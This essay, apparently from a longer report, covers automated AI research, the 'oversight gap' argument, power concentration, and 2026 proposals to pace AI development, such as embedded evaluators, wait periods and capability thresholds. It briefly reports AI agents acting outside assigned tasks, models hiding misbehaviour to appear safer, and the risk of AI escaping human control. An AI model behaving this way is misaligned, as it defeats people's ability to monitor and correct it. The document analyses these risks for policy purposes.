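His optimism requires machines to carry on what people value. A machine civilisation could be enormously productive even if none of the machines felt anything, and Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland without children. Even if the machines were conscious, calling them heirs assumes that passing on knowledge and culture matters more than the survival of the people who created them, while few parents who want their children to outlive them would accept being killed to make room for them.

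Kurzweil expected people to avoid this choice by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that tiny devices in the brain would connect it to computers, and that the artificial part would eventually do nearly all of a person's thinking. He regarded a person as a pattern of information that could survive a gradual change of material, as a river keeps its shape while its water changes.

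Kurzweil's prediction requires brain interfaces to be affordable for everyone and to develop about as fast as AI, but so far AI has advanced much faster. Even with perfect interfaces, the biological brain might be the slowest part of the combination, as human partners eventually were in computer chess. Employers would then have no reason to prefer a merged worker to a machine alone. If Kurzweil is right about identity, the worker could discard her biological brain and remain herself, but otherwise she would have built a replacement that has her memories.

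## Human control of AI that builds its successors

Moravec's description of machines as humanity's heirs fits only if they carry on what people value. Someone has to notice when they don't, and so far that has mostly been the people who build them, so replacing programmers affects control over AI as well as jobs. A company could keep control after dismissing most of its engineers if the rest checked everything important, but even a full staff could lose it by approving changes without reading them.

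### Losing the people who notice faults

According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI's work for errors. The paper calls the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". The argument that automation will widen this gap runs roughly as follows:

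1. People who write and test AI systems find many faults in the course of that work.
2. When AI does the work, fewer people are in a position to find faults, and those who remain gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need.
3. AI systems sometimes do things their makers did not intend, and a system that helps to build its successor can pass such a flaw on.
4. Automated research produces more to check, and each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger step.
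5. Serious flaws are therefore more likely to survive from one generation to the next, until the systems are too capable for people to correct.

The first half of premise 3 is no longer in doubt, because during 2026 agents from several companies acted outside the tasks people had given them. The second half can be true even if the machine intends nothing. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 prepared safety training data for a stronger model, anything it overlooked would also have been missing from that model's training.

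The risk of a lasting flaw adds up over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 20% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and that a flaw nobody catches at the time stays for good. If checkers catch nine flaws in ten, the chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If they catch only half, it is 65%. At one generation a year, people would have a decade to notice that something was wrong, but in an intelligence explosion they might have only two years.

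The main reply is that AI can also make checking easier. It leaves extensive records of its work, and companies can monitor it more closely than any employee would accept. It can also take over routine tasks, giving researchers more time for review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* compares this to modern programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could in machine code and still get roughly what they intended. Automated researchers could also speed up safety research. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents found better ways to curb unwanted behavior in small models than experienced researchers had proposed.

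This reply succeeds only if researchers can measure safety nearly as well as capability, which is difficult because a model can appear safer by hiding its misbehaviour. The AI systems that do the checking must also not share the faults of the systems they check, and companies must use the time saved by automation to do more checking. More automation does not automatically lead to more oversight. At the company whose developers doubled their output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before.

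The pessimistic argument fails if companies can discover a flaw late and go back to an earlier, sound model, or if a few well-equipped people can supervise millions of AI researchers. Nobody has good evidence about either, but the recent trend is discouraging. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

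### How a short lead could become decisive

People might lose control of AI, and even if they don't, a few of them might use it to gain control over everyone else. Altman warned of both dangers in September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the others. A court can restrain a ministry partly because its judges can understand what the ministry is doing.

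An intelligence explosion threatens these checks because it enlarges leads. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, and progress is ten times faster than today, the leader is ahead by what would take five years at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could in this way turn a modest lead in military research, for example in cyberwarfare, into a decisive one. A rival that saw this coming might attack, or threaten to, while it still could.

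A company's leaders could gain power by keeping their best systems secret and using them to influence officials. They would also depend on fewer employees. The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September helped bring concerns about AI safety into the mainstream, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company with automated researchers would have few people left whose resignation could have that effect. Leaders could gain power this way much faster than people would lose political influence in the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

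Several things could stop a lead from becoming decisive. A new weapon is of little use until factories have built it and soldiers have tested it. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give rivals time to respond. Rivals can also copy the leader's work, and some new abilities help defenders more than attackers. A lead is therefore most dangerous when it lies entirely in software and the leader can keep it secret.

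### Reporting and inspection

Chan and colleagues want governments first to find out how far automation has gone. Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures. Five of them are listed here, with an obvious weakness of each:

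| Measure | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to compute | Whether AI is replacing staff | Also rises when chips cost more |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | How much checking people do | Time spent reviewing may not mean understanding |
| AI's part in major decisions, from staff surveys | Who really decides on training and release | Depends on frank answers |
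| Faults in AI's work, by how closely people checked it | Whether checking keeps up | Includes only faults that somebody finds |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Which decisions people have given up | Practice may differ from the rules |

The measures are more useful in combination. A regulator would have good reason to worry, for example, if AI were taking a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more faults. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the proposal doesn't define when automation becomes excessive, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which values of their published measures would trigger limits. Even a stated number may not prevent disagreement, as Anthropic's dispute with METR over Anthropic's own threshold showed.

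Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust officials to act on figures it couldn't see.

Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent evaluators inside them. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear plants and supervise banks closely. An evaluator with an employee's access can see how a company trains a model, while one who tests only the finished product has to guess. But evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may not be able to publish what they find, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report. Inspectors with legal powers would be in a stronger position. Governments could abuse those powers, though, and Chan and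 colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except its favourite.

### The call to slow down

A more ambitious proposal is to slow AI development itself. Its slogan, "pacing the frontier", was the title of an open letter in July 2026. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted in mid-August that companies had still made no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and several AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test these models.

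Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and one of the summer's incidents had convinced him that more capable agents with similar flaws could cause catastrophic damage.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Using them to study the risks of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the behaviour that worries researchers, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted the time for more careful operations, testing, research on what happens inside models, and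 alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what people intend.

Under his plan, each leading company would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government support for this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

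Altman and Hassabis supported the plan, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed with Amodei but doubted that research would slow down. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it wouldn't weaken the feedback loop, which runs on models inside the companies. It would also widen the gap between the abilities available to the companies and those available to everyone else.

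Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leader can benefit from rules that keep its rivals behind. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry write the rules, though it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

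### Limits on speed and on capability

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both made more specific proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit meant to stop AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace for the whole industry. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

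Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay probably set Anthropic's research back by less than six weeks.

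Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check when the safety work is good enough for training to begin. It does accept that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-offering documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading company. The table shows how many days each generation would take if work on the next one couldn't start until the wait was over:

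| Without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 7 | 21 | 67 | 97 |

A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by 8% but triples the length of a one-week generation. In Ord's analysis, progress can grow to infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero, which a fixed wait prevents. The rule would therefore slow companies fairly little now and restrain them most during an explosion.

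The table overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic also exempts work on safety and security, and itself decides what belongs in that category. A method that makes a model more reliable may also make it a better researcher. And a company could improve the software around its old model without waiting.

In a statement, OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead of speed. It argued that AI far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if it were perfectly aligned. The proposal would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people could still monitor the models.

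The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a few days earlier, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* word fragments that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

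A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of ⅛ has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity doesn't depend on a set of exam questions that models soon master, but companies can compare results only if they use the same unseen text and divide it into fragments in the same way. Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what matters for automated research, because the second phase of training can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity and might have to rely mostly on them.

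### Rivals and international agreements

OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. A national law would solve this problem among American companies but not between countries.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes a leading company can raise industry standards by example, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify this, and that a company could set an example from second place.

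Lifland (2026) argues for going much further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He says the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. In his view, the United States should resume only if negotiations fail and China is determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without falling behind.

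This disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If it takes many years, no American lead is long enough and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Even Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the current lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months.

But ChinaTalk also argues that an American slowdown would slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Suppose American companies worked at half their usual pace for a year. If Chinese companies kept up their usual pace, they would gain six months and the American lead would almost disappear. If having less to copy slowed them to three quarters of their usual pace, they would gain only three months. The United States might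 therefore manage a moderate slowdown alone, but probably not one lasting the many years that Lifland wants.

A longer slowdown would need an agreement that each side could verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were computing. A limit on chips alone would become less effective as software improved. If software efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, countries would have to cut their compute by two thirds each year to hold effective compute constant. Chan and colleagues recommend research on verification and closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular work.

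They also want governments to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them in war games, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

So far, governments and companies have mostly agreed to share information. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with American technology companies supports measures similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of them, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. None of these measures limits how fast a company may automate its research.
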